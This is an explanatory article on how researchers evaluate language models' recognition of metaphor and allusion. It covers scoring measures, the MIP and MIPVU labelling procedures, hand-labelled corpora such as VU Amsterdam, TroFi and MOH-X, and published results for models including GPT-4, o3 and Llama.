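# Testing whether language models recognise metaphor and allusion

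## What is being tested, and why it is hard to score

Figurative language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning, and metaphor is its best-known form. Allusion is a related device in which a writer refers indirectly to another text, person or story and expects the reader to recognise it. People use both in conversation and journalism as well as in poetry, and a reader who misses them can misunderstand a passage despite knowing every word.

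Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text full of metaphors and allusions. Linguists, computer scientists and literary scholars now test whether the models recognise them. Some want a research tool, because marking the metaphors in a text by hand is slow. Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models*, tested ten models for doing this on a larger scale. Others want to know what the models understand. Tong (2026), in *Dissecting Incongruity*, argues that metaphor is so common that a model unable to process it would be much less useful to the people who talk to it. Most published studies tested models older than those in use in December 2026, and each score applies only to the model tested, at the date it was tested.

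### The figures and their borders

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. In one of Tong's examples, "He attacked every point in her argument", the target is argument and the source is war. Dictionaries list this sense of "attack", so the metaphor is conventional. "Fear coiled around his heart", which describes fear as a snake, is novel because the dictionary Tong consulted gives "coil" only a physical sense, the movement of something long and thin.

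A simile uses a word such as "like" or "as" to mark the comparison, as in "my love's like a red, red rose". An idiom is a set phrase with a meaning of its own, such as "red herring" for a misleading clue. In irony, the speaker means something at odds with the words, often their opposite. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) includes the remark "Great idea, let's ignore the warnings and eat sushi from the gas station", which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mistook for genuine agreement.

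Holt (2015), in *Ex Ante Allusions*, gives Leonard Cohen's lines "And maybe I had miles to drive / And promises to keep" as an example of allusion. Cohen does not name Robert Frost, but a reader who knows "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening" will hear its ending in them. Allusion differs from text reuse, in which a writer takes wording from an earlier text, whether or not they want the reader to notice. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, a study of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, stresses that two passages can share much of their vocabulary with no allusion between them, and that an allusion may need no shared vocabulary. In McCarthy's *Suttree*, some men are discussing a death, and "All agreed that the day of his death was a cold one". The words are ordinary, but Cameron hears in them W. H. Auden's elegy for Yeats ("The day of his death was a dark cold day"). The connection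 is convincing only because of the funeral talk and the comic change of tone.

Researchers draw the line between metaphor, simile and idiom in different places, and their choice affects the scores. Tong counts similes as metaphors but excludes idioms, citing evidence that people process idioms and metaphors differently. Fuoli and colleagues count similes and some idioms, such as "have your cake and eat it", but exclude "red herring" because present-day readers can see no likeness between the fish and a misleading clue. One of their models marked "red herring" as a metaphor but did not mark the description of a film as "about as funny as a root canal". Fuoli and colleagues counted both answers as discrepancies with the human coders. They suggest the model may have missed the simile because it was following the school rule that a simile is not a metaphor.

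### Noticing, locating, explaining, judging intention

"Recognise" covers at least four abilities. A model might notice that a metaphor or allusion is present, locate it in the text, explain it, or judge that the writer intended it.

The simplest tests measure whether a model notices a metaphor or allusion. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, gave models short sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" and had them answer "literal" or "metaphoric". Both sentences use the same adjective, so a model can't answer from the adjective alone. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses a longer pair, in which "hung in the air between them" first describes words and then a banner held up by wires.

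Locating metaphors requires more of a model, which must search the text and decide where each expression begins and ends. Fuoli and colleagues gave their models whole film reviews and had them tag every metaphorical expression. In "a member of that undistinguished club", the human coders tagged the entire phrase, but the model tagged only "club".

Detection, which many researchers call identification, consists of noticing a figure and locating it. Interpretation is explaining what the figure means. Li and colleagues tested interpretation by pairing a metaphor with a paraphrase, such as "The politician is glass" with "The politician is transparent", and having the model label the paraphrase apt or inapt. In a harder version, the model must write the explanation itself. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 questions, each with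 an ideal answer to grade against. A literary question might require the model to recognise an allusion or to explain how a change of voice alters a passage.

A model can be better at detecting metaphors than at interpreting them, or the reverse. On Li and colleagues' noun metaphors, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B labelled 84.0% of the sentences correctly and judged 72.7% of the paraphrases correctly. Mistral 7B, another small open model, did better on the paraphrases, judging 76.5% of them correctly and labelling 64.5% of the sentences correctly. The two tasks used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap, but a detection score is clearly a poor substitute for an interpretation score.

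With allusion, too, identifying the source is different from explaining what the reference does in the text. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) discusses Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the narrator compares the elderly Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". A model that names the Book of Revelation has identified the source but hasn't explained the comparison. In one reading, the heavenly imagery is connected with Madam Bæk's failing health and approaching death. In another, the passage is gently comic because a practical woman inspects heaven as she would inspect a town.

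A further question is whether the writer meant the figure. People who speak of attacking an argument may not be thinking of war. Some theorists use the term "deliberate metaphor" only when the writer wants the reader to think of the source (here, war) as well as the target (argument). For allusion, the question is whether the writer intended the echo or the two passages resemble each other by chance.

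### Giving the model the task

A researcher prompts a model by giving it the passage and a description of the task in ordinary language. In few-shot prompting, the researcher also includes a few solved examples. Li and colleagues put four before each test sentence in their labelling tasks, and Fuoli and colleagues compared four with eight. In fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model further on labelled texts, which changes the model itself. Fuoli and colleagues trained on 80% of a collection of 94 film reviews and tested on the rest.

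Examples and fine-tuning also teach a model the labellers' conventions, such as whether a simile counts as a metaphor. Its score can then improve because it has learned these conventions or because it has become better at recognising metaphor.

### Scoring one passage

Suppose human labellers mark 12 words in a 100-word passage as metaphorical. Their marks are the reference labels. A model then marks 15 words, 9 of which are among the labellers' 12.

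| | Labellers: metaphorical | Labellers: not metaphorical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: metaphorical | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Model: not metaphorical | 3 | 82 | 85 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's findings that are right, which is 9 out of 15, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds, which is 9 out of 12, or 0.75. A model can raise its precision by marking only the obvious cases, or its recall by marking nearly everything, but raising one this way lowers the other. Researchers therefore usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model that marked all 100 words would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.12, but an F1 of only 0.21.

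Accuracy, the share of all words on which the model and the labellers agree, is much higher at 91% (9 plus 82 out of 100). But a model that marks nothing at all would reach 88%, because the labellers left 88 words unmarked. When most words are literal, high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises metaphor.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement expected by chance. The labellers mark 12% of the words and the model marks 15%. If both placed their marks at random, they would both mark a word 1.8% of the time (0.12 × 0.15) and both leave it unmarked 74.8% of the time (0.88 × 0.85), so they would agree on 76.6% of the words. They actually agree on 91%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.91 − 0.766) ÷ (1 − 0.766), or about 0.62. For the model that marks nothing, kappa is zero. Researchers also use kappa to measure how well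 two human labellers agree. Kappa is not interchangeable with F1, although their values are close in this example.

Scores also depend on the unit counted. Fuoli and colleagues scored each word or word-piece separately, so a model that tags only "club" in "a member of that undistinguished club" gets credit for one of the six words. It would get no credit if the scorer required the exact phrase.

### Why the reference labels are uncertain

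All of these measures treat the reference labels as correct. That is a generous assumption for figurative language, partly because the labels include many metaphors that readers hardly notice. In *Metaphor in usage*, Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2010) analysed samples of British English and found that about one word in 7.5 was related to metaphor. The share was 18.5% in academic texts, 16.4% in news, 11.7% in fiction and 7.7% in conversation. Fiction ranks below academic prose because most of these metaphors are like "attack an argument", which hardly anyone notices. *Metaphor in communication* reports that only 4.36% of a collection of 24,762 metaphors were even potentially deliberate. One of Fuoli and colleagues' models missed the "near" in "the very near future", which lowers its recall even though an ordinary reader would read the phrase in much the same way.

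Readers also disagree about borderline cases, even when they are trained and follow written rules. Fuoli and colleagues report that their own coders averaged a kappa of 0.85, and that earlier researchers reported kappas of 0.56 to 0.70 with one well-known labelling procedure and 0.74 to 0.88 with its successor. Some of the disagreement comes from the language itself. When a reviewer calls *Alien* "a dark, enclosed horror film", the film is dark both visually and in mood, and the reviewer probably meant both. If two careful labellers disagree about such a word, a model's "error" on it may only show which of them it resembles.

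Literary scholars disagree over more than single words. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954) discuss a critic who read John Donne's line about the "moving of th'earth" as an allusion to the new astronomy, in which the earth goes round the sun. They thought Donne meant an earthquake, since the earth's motion through space is smooth and an earthquake brings the "harmes and feares" that the poem mentions. For explanations of this kind, Hershcovich and colleagues propose that graders judge separately whether an answer contains plain errors, how well its evidence supports the reading, and how plausible they personally find it. Two scholars can prefer different readings of Madam Bæk's arrival and still agree that a third has no support in the text. Hershcovich and colleagues say the reliability of such grading still needs testing.

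The author could in principle settle some of these disputes, but authors seldom record what they intended. This is a problem for allusion because definitions of it often include intention. Holt cites the philosopher Göran Hermerén, who holds that an allusion occurs only if the artist intended to make people think of the earlier work, people do think of it, and they recognise that the artist wanted them to. Under that definition, a test-maker needs evidence of what the author intended, and Holt's examples show how hard this is to find. In Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), a character remarks that in about thirty-five years they will be dead, and Hemingway killed himself in 1961. Holt thinks this is probably a coincidence but cannot rule out that Hemingway planned it.

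Wimsatt and Beardsley held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds, and they applied the argument to allusion. Their example was T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", whose speaker has heard the mermaids singing. Donne has a line about learning to hear mermaids sing. Eliot was alive and a critic could have written to ask him about it, but they thought his reply would have no bearing on the poem. They thought the critic should ask whether the line makes sense with Donne in mind, and conceded that this might yield no certain answer. A test-maker who follows them gets labels that record a critic's view of what fits, but would have few labels under Hermerén's account.

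An allusion also relies on the reader's familiarity with the thing mentioned, according to an *Oxford Dictionary of Literary Terms* definition that Holt quotes. So a model that misses the allusion to Frost in Cohen's lines may be a poor reader of allusions or may simply not know the poem, and its wrong answer doesn't show which. The labellers' knowledge is limited too. If a model finds a real echo of a book that none of them has read, the scorer will count it as a false alarm. Recognition can also be partial. Wimsatt and Beardsley cite F. O. Matthiessen's view that an attentive reader of *The Waste Land* can feel the contrast between the modern Thames and an idealised one without knowing that the refrain comes from Spenser. A test that gives credit only for naming the source would miss that kind of reading.

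Famous passages bring the opposite problem, because the model's training data may include explanations of them. Contamination is the presence of test items, or commentary on them, in that data. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes several forms, including the test item word for word, a paraphrase, the document it came from, and later discussion of the test, and notes that they inflate scores to different degrees. Literature is especially exposed, since critics have been explaining the best-known allusions in print for generations. Wimsatt and Beardsley's essay is on the open web, for example, so a model that connects Eliot's mermaids with Donne could be repeating it. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore recommend less familiar works, but fewer scholars have written about those, which leaves the test-maker with less to check the answers against.

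The wording of the question can also reveal that there is something to find. Asking "What does this passage allude to?" cannot show whether a model would have noticed the allusion unprompted, and it may lead the model to report an allusion where none exists. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote questions that took claims about health, science and general knowledge for granted, and put them to models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. When the user demanded a piece of writing with evidence for the claim, the failure rate rose to 37–70%. These were factual claims and the percentages will not apply to poetry, but a question that presupposes an allusion puts the model under the same sort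 of pressure to accept the premise.

The usual remedy is to include null items, passages that contain no figure or allusion, and count how often the model finds one anyway. *(RSA)^2* (2025) tests irony this way, using 50 scenarios in which a speaker is being ironic and 50 altered versions in which the speaker means exactly what the words say. Each remark has four candidate meanings. A model that always chose the non-literal meaning would get full marks on the ironic scenarios alone, but only half marks on the combined set. Null items for allusion are harder to make, because someone has to be sure that the passage echoes no other text. Cameron quotes Tennyson's warning that no one can write a passage without a parallel somewhere in the world's literature.

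## Metaphor corpora labelled by hand

Null items are easier to find for metaphor than for allusion because linguists have gone through long stretches of ordinary text and marked each word as metaphorical or not. Researchers score detection systems against these labelled collections, or corpora. The meaning of a score depends on the rules the labellers followed, and the most influential rules date from 2007.

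### The Metaphor Identification Procedure

Until then, metaphor researchers often relied on intuition and did not state their criteria, so it was hard to compare one study's counts with another's. The Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, a team of metaphor scholars from several disciplines, proposed a fixed series of steps, the Metaphor Identification Procedure. The analyst works as follows:

1. Read the whole text to get its general meaning.
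2. Divide it into lexical units. Most are single words, but "let alone" is one unit because its meaning does not come from "let" and "alone".
3. Work out what each unit means in this context.
4. Look for a more basic meaning that the unit has elsewhere in present-day language. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, older or closer to bodily action, and need not be the most frequent.
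5. Decide whether the contextual meaning contrasts with the basic one but makes sense by comparison with it. If so, mark the unit as metaphorical.

The group's worked example is a newspaper sentence about the Indian politician Sonia Gandhi, who has "struggled" to persuade Indians she is "fit to wear the mantle" of the dynasty "into which she married". "Struggled" here means making an effort against other people's opinions, but its basic meaning is physical, as when a child struggles and kicks. We understand the abstract effort by comparing it with the physical one, so the word is metaphorical. "Fit", "wear", "mantle", "dynasty" and "into" (the family is treated as a container) are also metaphorical, which makes six of the sentence's 27 units.

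The sentence opens with "For years", and "for" has a more basic meaning, in which someone receives something ("a cup of tea for you"). The two meanings contrast, but at the last step the group could find no way to understand a length of time by comparison with a recipient, so it left "for" unmarked. The decision on "fit" was less clear. The meaning "suitable" is centuries older than "healthy", but the group chose "healthy" as the basic meaning because people experience health physically. An analyst who gave more weight to which meaning was older could have left the word unmarked.

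The Pragglejaz Group did not claim that writers intend these metaphors or that ordinary readers notice them. They also warned that an unmarked word may still be figurative in another way, such as exaggeration. A whole passage can even be figurative without containing a marked word. The fog at the start of Dickens's *Bleak House* stands for the obscurity of the English legal system, but it is also real fog in the novel's London, so the words describing it have their ordinary meanings and the analyst marks none of them.

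### What MIPVU added

In 2010 researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published MIPVU, an extended version of MIP. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019) reprint the full manual in *MIPVU*. The main addition concerns similes. When a writer says of a racing cyclist that "he wings up high, like an eagle", the word "eagle" is literal, so an analyst using MIP would not mark it. Under MIPVU the analyst labels it a direct metaphor and codes "like" separately as a signal. MIPVU also has a label for implicit metaphor, in which a word such as "it" stands in for an earlier metaphor. If a writer calls a decision a "step" and then talks of "realizing it", the analyst labels the "it" too. For newly coined compounds, the analyst checks each part separately.

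MIPVU also relies more on a dictionary. A basic meaning has to appear in a current dictionary for general users, and two separately numbered senses count as sufficiently distinct. "Ardent" once described heat as well as feeling, but the dictionary the Amsterdam team used lists only the feeling, so "ardent lover" does not count as a metaphor.

The two procedures can give different results for the same word. In "He squirreled away their savings", the Pragglejaz Group took the verb's basic meaning from the noun "squirrel", the animal. MIPVU compares meanings only within a word class, so it can't use the noun's meaning. If an analyst is still unsure for lack of context, the MIPVU manual's rule is "When In Doubt, Leave It In", and the analyst adds a code that marks the case as borderline.

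### Labelling by word and by phrase

In both procedures the analyst judges words, with exceptions for units such as phrasal verbs. Fuoli and colleagues illustrate the cost of this with a bereaved parent's remark in an interview: "We were just forcibly thrown into this awful universe" of misery and pointlessness. Word by word, the analysis runs roughly like this:

| Word | Basic meaning | Meaning here | Metaphorical? |
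|---|---|---|---|
| forcibly | by physical force | against the parents' will | possibly |
| thrown | sent through the air by hand | put suddenly into a new state | yes |
| into | movement into a physical space | entry into that state | yes |
| universe | space and everything in it | life after the child's death | yes |

Fuoli and colleagues mention "thrown", "universe" and possibly "forcibly". "Into" belongs in the table if the analyst follows the Pragglejaz Group's reasoning about marrying "into" a dynasty.

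An analyst who works by phrase would mark the whole utterance as one metaphor, in which losing a child is like being hurled into another world. This is much closer to what the parent was describing, but analysts could more easily disagree about where the metaphor starts or ends. Fuoli and colleagues labelled their film reviews by phrase and limited such disagreement by keeping each marked stretch as short as possible. Under their rule for modifiers, "sunken ship" in "a sunken ship of a movie" is a single metaphor because real ships sink.

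The choice can change a model's score a good deal. If a model tags only "thrown" and "universe", its precision against the four words labelled in the table is 1.00 and its recall is 0.50, for an F1 of 0.67. If the reference label is instead the nine-word phrase and the scorer counts words, recall drops to 0.22 and F1 to 0.36.

### How far trained labellers agree

The Pragglejaz Group tested MIP on six analysts, all senior linguists who had worked on the project together for five years. Each independently labelled a newspaper comment piece of 676 words and a television discussion of 668. Kappa was 0.70 for the newspaper piece and 0.56 for the discussion, the figures Fuoli and colleagues cite. A second method of calculation gave 0.72 and 0.62. The group mentions, without adopting, one common view that a kappa of 0.80 is adequate and anything under 0.60 is unreliable.

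All six analysts agreed on about 85% of the words, but most of these were words that nobody thought metaphorical. Of the 166 words that at least one analyst marked in the newspaper piece, all six marked only 48. Individual totals ranged from 78 to 125 words in the newspaper piece and from 34 to 97 in the discussion text. The group describes these differences as lasting personal tendencies, which discussion among the analysts reduces. Prepositions such as "to" and "between" caused some of the splits.

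Agreement was higher with MIPVU. Steen and colleagues ran five tests covering 6,659 words, in which four analysts worked independently. They report an average kappa of about 0.85 (Fleiss' version, which handles more than two labellers) and unanimous decisions on about 92% of words. That kappa is within the range of 0.74 to 0.88 that Fuoli and colleagues cite. The written rules may not fully explain the agreement, since the analysts also trained together, met to settle hard cases and kept a record of their decisions. They still disagreed on some words. One sentence describes employees as a cost and then says the employer should keep "this cost" low. Two of the four analysts marked the first "cost", and only one marked the second.

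There is little point in demanding that a model match the labels more closely than trained analysts match each other.

### Three corpora

The VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus came out of the MIPVU project. Steen and colleagues took excerpts from BNC-Baby, a four-million-word selection from the British National Corpus, in four genres: academic writing, news, fiction and conversation. They picked fragments at random from the beginnings, middles and ends of files, and dropped a few files that were too short or too difficult to follow. They had planned to label a tenth of every file, but the work was so slow that they covered only half the files. The corpus contains 186,688 lexical units, split roughly equally among the genres. The earlier figure of one metaphor-related word in 7.5, or 13.6%, comes from this corpus.

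The team left all 6,180 instances of "of" and "for" unmarked by policy. About 7% of the marked words are borderline cases. Only 336 words belong to direct metaphors such as similes. Nearly all the other marked words are indirect metaphors, and the team estimates that 99% of these are conventional. A model could therefore miss every novel metaphor in the corpus with little effect on its score.

TroFi, short for "Trope Finder", is older and narrower. *A Clustering Approach for the Nearly Unsupervised Recognition of Nonliteral Language* (Birke and Sarkar, 2006) describes a program that sorts a verb's uses into literal and nonliteral. For example, it should classify "pour" as literal when someone pours cognac from a bottle and as nonliteral when music pours out of windows. To test the program, Birke and Sarkar labelled 1,298 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* by hand, covering 25 verbs.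 "Nonliteral" meant anything that was not literal, so idioms and phrasal verbs counted along with metaphors. The second labeller had only a few examples for guidance, yet agreement on a sample of 200 sentences reached a kappa of 0.77.

In this set, some verbs are labelled mostly literal and others mostly nonliteral. "Absorb" is nonliteral in 62 of 66 sentences, and "lend" is literal in 77 of 92. Based on Birke and Sarkar's counts, a program that ignored the sentence and always gave each verb its more common label would be right 71% of the time.

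Researchers now mostly use a larger version of TroFi, which has 3,737 sentences covering 50 verbs, according to Wang's *Interpretable Computational Metaphor Processing* (2026). The program sorted the sentences first and Birke and Sarkar then corrected the results, so these labels are only partly independent of a machine. Wang says no agreement figure exists for TroFi, but this overlooks the figure of 0.77 for the hand-labelled sample.

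MOH-X began with *Metaphor as a Medium for Emotion*, in which Mohammad, Shutova and Turney (2016) studied whether a verb conveys more emotion when it is metaphorical ("Hillary brushed off the accusations") than when it is literal ("He brushed off the snow"). As Wang describes it, they took example sentences from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, for verbs with between three and ten senses. Ten people recruited online judged each sentence, and the researchers kept the 1,639 on which at least 70% of them agreed. In separate work, Shutova and colleagues then created MOH-X by selecting 647 of these sentences in which the verb has a clear noun as its subject or object.

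Discarding the disputed sentences gives clean labels but removes the borderline cases that make real texts hard. MOH-X should therefore be easier for a model than ordinary prose.

| | VU Amsterdam | TroFi (larger version) | MOH-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | British texts in four genres | *Wall Street Journal* | WordNet example sentences |
| What has a label | every lexical unit | one verb per sentence | one verb per sentence |
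| Size | 186,688 units | 3,737 sentences | 647 sentences |
| Share metaphorical | 13.6% | 43.5% (nonliteral) | about 49% |
| Agreement | kappa about 0.85 | kappa 0.77, on 200 of the original sentences | at least 70% of ten judges |

### Detectors trained on the corpora

Before chatbots, researchers trained specialised programs on these labels. The program typically received a sentence with one word marked and classified that word as metaphorical or literal. The VU corpus became the standard test through two public competitions. *Using GPT-4 for Conventional Metaphor Detection in English News Texts* (Liang, Dorst and colleagues, 2025) gives the best F1 as 0.651 in the 2018 competition and 0.769 in the 2020 one, and cites a 2022 system that reached 0.794.

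The stronger systems started from a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. MelBERT, from 2021, also incorporates MIP. It compares a numerical representation of the word in its sentence with one of the same word on its own, and learns which differences are associated with metaphor. A second component checks whether the word fits its neighbours, since metaphors often involve odd combinations such as "The car drinks gasoline". Wang points out that oddness is an unreliable sign of metaphor. People in the British National Corpus "spend" time more often than they "spend" money, so the metaphor looks normal, while "My car reads gasoline" is odd but not a metaphor.

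MelBERT scored an F1 of 0.785 on the 2018 release of the VU data and 0.723 on the 2020 release. Wang's system, RoPPT, reached 0.791 and 0.728 by ignoring words with little grammatical connection to the target. Its advantage was greatest in sentences of more than 40 words, where it scored 0.811 and Wang's rerun of MelBERT scored 0.776.

Wang also reports how detectors trained on the VU corpus scored on the other two corpora without further training. MelBERT scored 0.792 on MOH-X and 0.620 on TroFi, while RoPPT scored 0.801 and 0.633. The TroFi scores are very poor, because a program that labelled every verb in TroFi metaphorical would get 0.606. This may be partly because TroFi's labellers used a different definition. If so, the detectors had learned the Amsterdam team's conventions, and a good score on the VU corpus is weaker evidence of recognising metaphor in general than it seems.

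### Using the corpora as a test

The VU corpus is useful for testing a present-day model because its definition of metaphor is detailed enough to put in a prompt and the level of human agreement is known. Analysts also judged more than 161,000 of its units unrelated to metaphor, so false alarms are easy to count. Given the Pragglejaz Group's warning about other kinds of figure, these units are null items for metaphor only.

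The original labels do not record what a metaphor means or whether the writer intended it to be noticed. Other researchers have since added labels for deliberateness to the VU corpus, but tests of interpretation need other material, such as the MUNCH dataset.

Another weakness is that most tests built on these corpora show the model one sentence at a time, although the first step of MIP is to read the whole text. Fuoli and colleagues criticise the tests for this. In MOH-X the average sentence has only eight words. The missing context can determine whether a sentence is metaphorical. In Birke and Sarkar's example, "She hit the ceiling" usually means that someone lost their temper, but if she broke her thumb while cheering for a football team, she probably hit an actual ceiling.

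All three corpora are in English. Labellers can adapt MIPVU to other languages, as the Amsterdam team did for Dutch, but many of its rules depend on English dictionaries and on how the British National Corpus divides up words. A model's score on these corpora does not show how well it handles metaphor in other languages, such as Chinese.

The corpora are also old and public, so contamination is a serious worry. Liang and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had been trained on the VU corpus's news texts. As a check, two of the researchers labelled four news articles that nobody had labelled for metaphor. The set has only 870 words, 125 of them metaphorical. The articles were already online, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them, but it could not have been trained on the new labels.

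## Asking models to mark the metaphors in a text

Detectors such as MelBERT judge whether one word, picked out by the researcher, is used metaphorically. With a chat model, the researcher can instead provide a text, explain what counts as a metaphor and ask the model to mark every one. Published F1 scores for this task in English range from below 0.10 to 0.79, and only part of that variation is due to differences between the models.

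### Whole film reviews

The 0.79 comes from Fuoli and colleagues, who used 94 film reviews from IMDb, totalling 59,147 words. Two of the researchers had marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions in these reviews for an earlier study. About nine in ten were conventional. Each model tagged whole reviews, which averaged 629 words.

Six of the ten models were OpenAI's: GPT-4.1 in three sizes, o3, o3 mini and o4 mini. The other four were small open models from Meta and DeepSeek. Some of the ten, including o3, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering.

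Fuoli and colleagues compared three ways of getting a model to mark metaphors. In the first, the model could consult the coders' codebook, which contained a definition, rules and examples. In the second, the model had only a prompt, which came in three versions. One had no examples, one had a few labelled sentences, and one had labelled sentences with the reasoning behind each label. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the reviews, which they did not try with the reasoning models. They ran everything five times, with a new split of the reviews for each round of fine-tuning.

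| Method | Best model | Median F1 | Middle half of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.79 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Prompt with worked reasoning | o3 | 0.76 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Codebook | o3 | 0.74 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Prompt with no examples | o3 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |

The codebook made almost no difference to o3, so the model must already have been using a definition of metaphor close to the coders' own. Examples helped a little, though going from four to eight added only 0.01. Across all the models, fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.07 and the codebook by 0.10. Small open models gained much less from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.02 over its codebook score, while GPT-4.1 improved by 0.15. Overall, the OpenAI models scored about 0.20 higher than the open ones.

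GPT-4.1 mini was trained on about 75 reviews that the same two people had marked, so some of its small lead over o3 may come from learning their habits, such as where they liked to end a phrase.

Fuoli and colleagues gave credit word by word, so a model's score depends on how much of each metaphorical phrase it tags. Suppose the coders marked eight single words and the six-word phrase "a member of that undistinguished club", and a model tagged the eight words plus "club". It found all nine metaphors but tagged only 9 of the 14 marked words, for a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78. If the scorer required exact phrases, the same model would have eight right out of nine and an F1 of 0.89. If any overlap counted, it would have a perfect score. An F1 of 0.79 could therefore come from a model that found every metaphor but tagged too few words, or from one that missed whole metaphors and tagged literal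 phrases.

### Where the model and the coders disagreed

To see what lay behind the score, Fuoli and colleagues examined the mismatches in 19 reviews marked by the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. (The caption of the table in their October 2025 preprint names o3. This must be a slip, because the text names GPT-4.1 mini and the researchers fine-tuned no reasoning models. Fuoli and colleagues published the study in *Applied Corpus Linguistics* in March 2026 with the same top score.) Two of the researchers gave each mismatch one or more reasons:

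| Reason | Only the coders marked it | Only the model marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional metaphor | 59 | 12 |
| Source and target hard to separate | 34 | 56 |
| Personification | 30 | 7 |
| Metaphor in the word or in the whole phrase | 22 | 26 |
| Grammatical form that suggests a metaphor | 21 | 7 |
| Explicit comparison | 10 | 0 |
| Literally and figuratively true at once | 8 | 6 |
| Metaphor in only part of a word | 5 | 4 |
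| No likeness that present-day readers can see | 0 | 12 |

The model most often missed metaphors that English speakers use without noticing, such as "spent their life in seclusion", which treats time as money, or "the film contains", which treats a film as a box. It also missed "the fury mother nature can unleash", which the coders read as describing nature as an angry woman. The coders used some grammatical clues that the model did not. For example, "approach" is usually literal as a verb and metaphorical as a noun, but the model left "I found this approach to be very clever" unmarked.

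The model missed ten explicit comparisons, even though the coders counted similes as metaphors and it had trained on their marks. Fuoli and colleagues suggest it may have been following the school rule that similes are not metaphors. If so, training on about 75 marked reviews was not enough to override that rule.

Many of the model's extra marks are defensible. One reviewer names three bad films with good ideas behind them, then says that *The Matrix* looks ready to "join the list". "List" is literal, since the reviewer has just given one, but the phrase also suggests a nonexistent official register of bad films. Only the model marked this phrase. In the "twice true" cases, both the literal and the metaphorical meaning apply, as with the "dark" *Alien*. *The Mod Squad* "tells the tale" of three criminals, which is literally what films do, but the coders also saw a comparison with a person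 telling an old story.

Fuoli and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatches are systematic and involve questions that metaphor scholars already dispute. This is plausible for "join the list". But the researchers who sorted the mismatches were looking for reasons and did not sort disagreements between two human coders in the same way, so it is unclear whether people would have trouble with the same cases. The largest group of misses also consists of expressions that count as metaphors under the coding rules.

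### Much lower scores with MIPVU labels

Liang and colleagues set a similar task and got very different results. They gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 sentences from the news texts of the VU Amsterdam corpus and asked it to list the words and put a 1 beside each conventional metaphor. They tried 25 prompts, each with zero, one, five and ten labelled examples, and repeated the experiment three times.

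Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4's F1 scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.23. Its best score was 0.304, from a plain instruction with one example. Precision was 0.55 but recall was only 0.21, so GPT-4 left almost four in five of the labelled metaphors unmarked. The 0.304 overstates its typical performance, because it is the best of a hundred combinations of prompt and number of examples, and a program that marked every word would have scored 0.27. Three detectors built on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, had scored between 0.779 and 0.797 on the news texts after training on the VU corpus.

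Much of the shortfall comes from how broadly the labels define metaphor. *Finding Challenging Metaphors that Confuse Pretrained Language Models* (2024) points out that MIP counts nearly any word not used in its most basic sense as a metaphor, including many words used in ordinary dictionary senses. In the sample that Liang and colleagues broke down by word class, prepositions such as "under" in "under strain" were the largest group of metaphors, with 193, ahead of 183 verbs and 125 nouns. GPT-4 typically found at most one of these prepositions when the prompt contained no examples, and eight when it contained ten.

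The answer format also lowered the score. GPT-4 sometimes returned incomplete lists. In one reply it wrote that labelling 21 sentences was a lengthy task and that it would demonstrate with the first three. The researchers asked again in such cases, but counted any word still unlabelled as literal.

The labels also excluded deliberate metaphors, so GPT-4 lost precision whenever it marked one. This can't have mattered much, because the exclusion lowered the share of words labelled metaphorical in the news texts only from about 16.4% to 15.4%. Even if GPT-4 had marked every deliberate metaphor, counting them as correct would raise its F1 only to about 0.38.

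Reimann and Scheffler (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Perform MIPVU-Inspired Automatic Metaphor Detection*, tried to help the models by turning the MIPVU procedure into a chain of questions. For each word, the model first explains the meaning in context, then writes a dictionary entry and picks out the most concrete sense. Next it answers whether the two meanings refer to the same concept. If they do, the word counts as literal. If they don't, the model answers whether the meanings are similar, and the word counts as a metaphor if they are.

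They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral-Small and GPT-4o-mini on part of the VU corpus and on posts from Christian discussion forums on Reddit. The best F1 on either set was 0.43, from the smaller Llama with help from a separate program that identifies dictionary senses. GPT-4o-mini, tested on a smaller sample, never scored above 0.21. MelBERT had scored 0.64 on one set and 0.72 on the other.

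The models marked far too many words as metaphors, whereas GPT-4 marked too few in Liang and colleagues' test. Without the extra program, Mistral-Small found 95% of the metaphors in the VU texts with a precision of 0.19. Its F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.30 for marking every word. The same two researchers report similar over-marking by Llama with simpler prompts in *The Struggles of Large Language Models* (2025).

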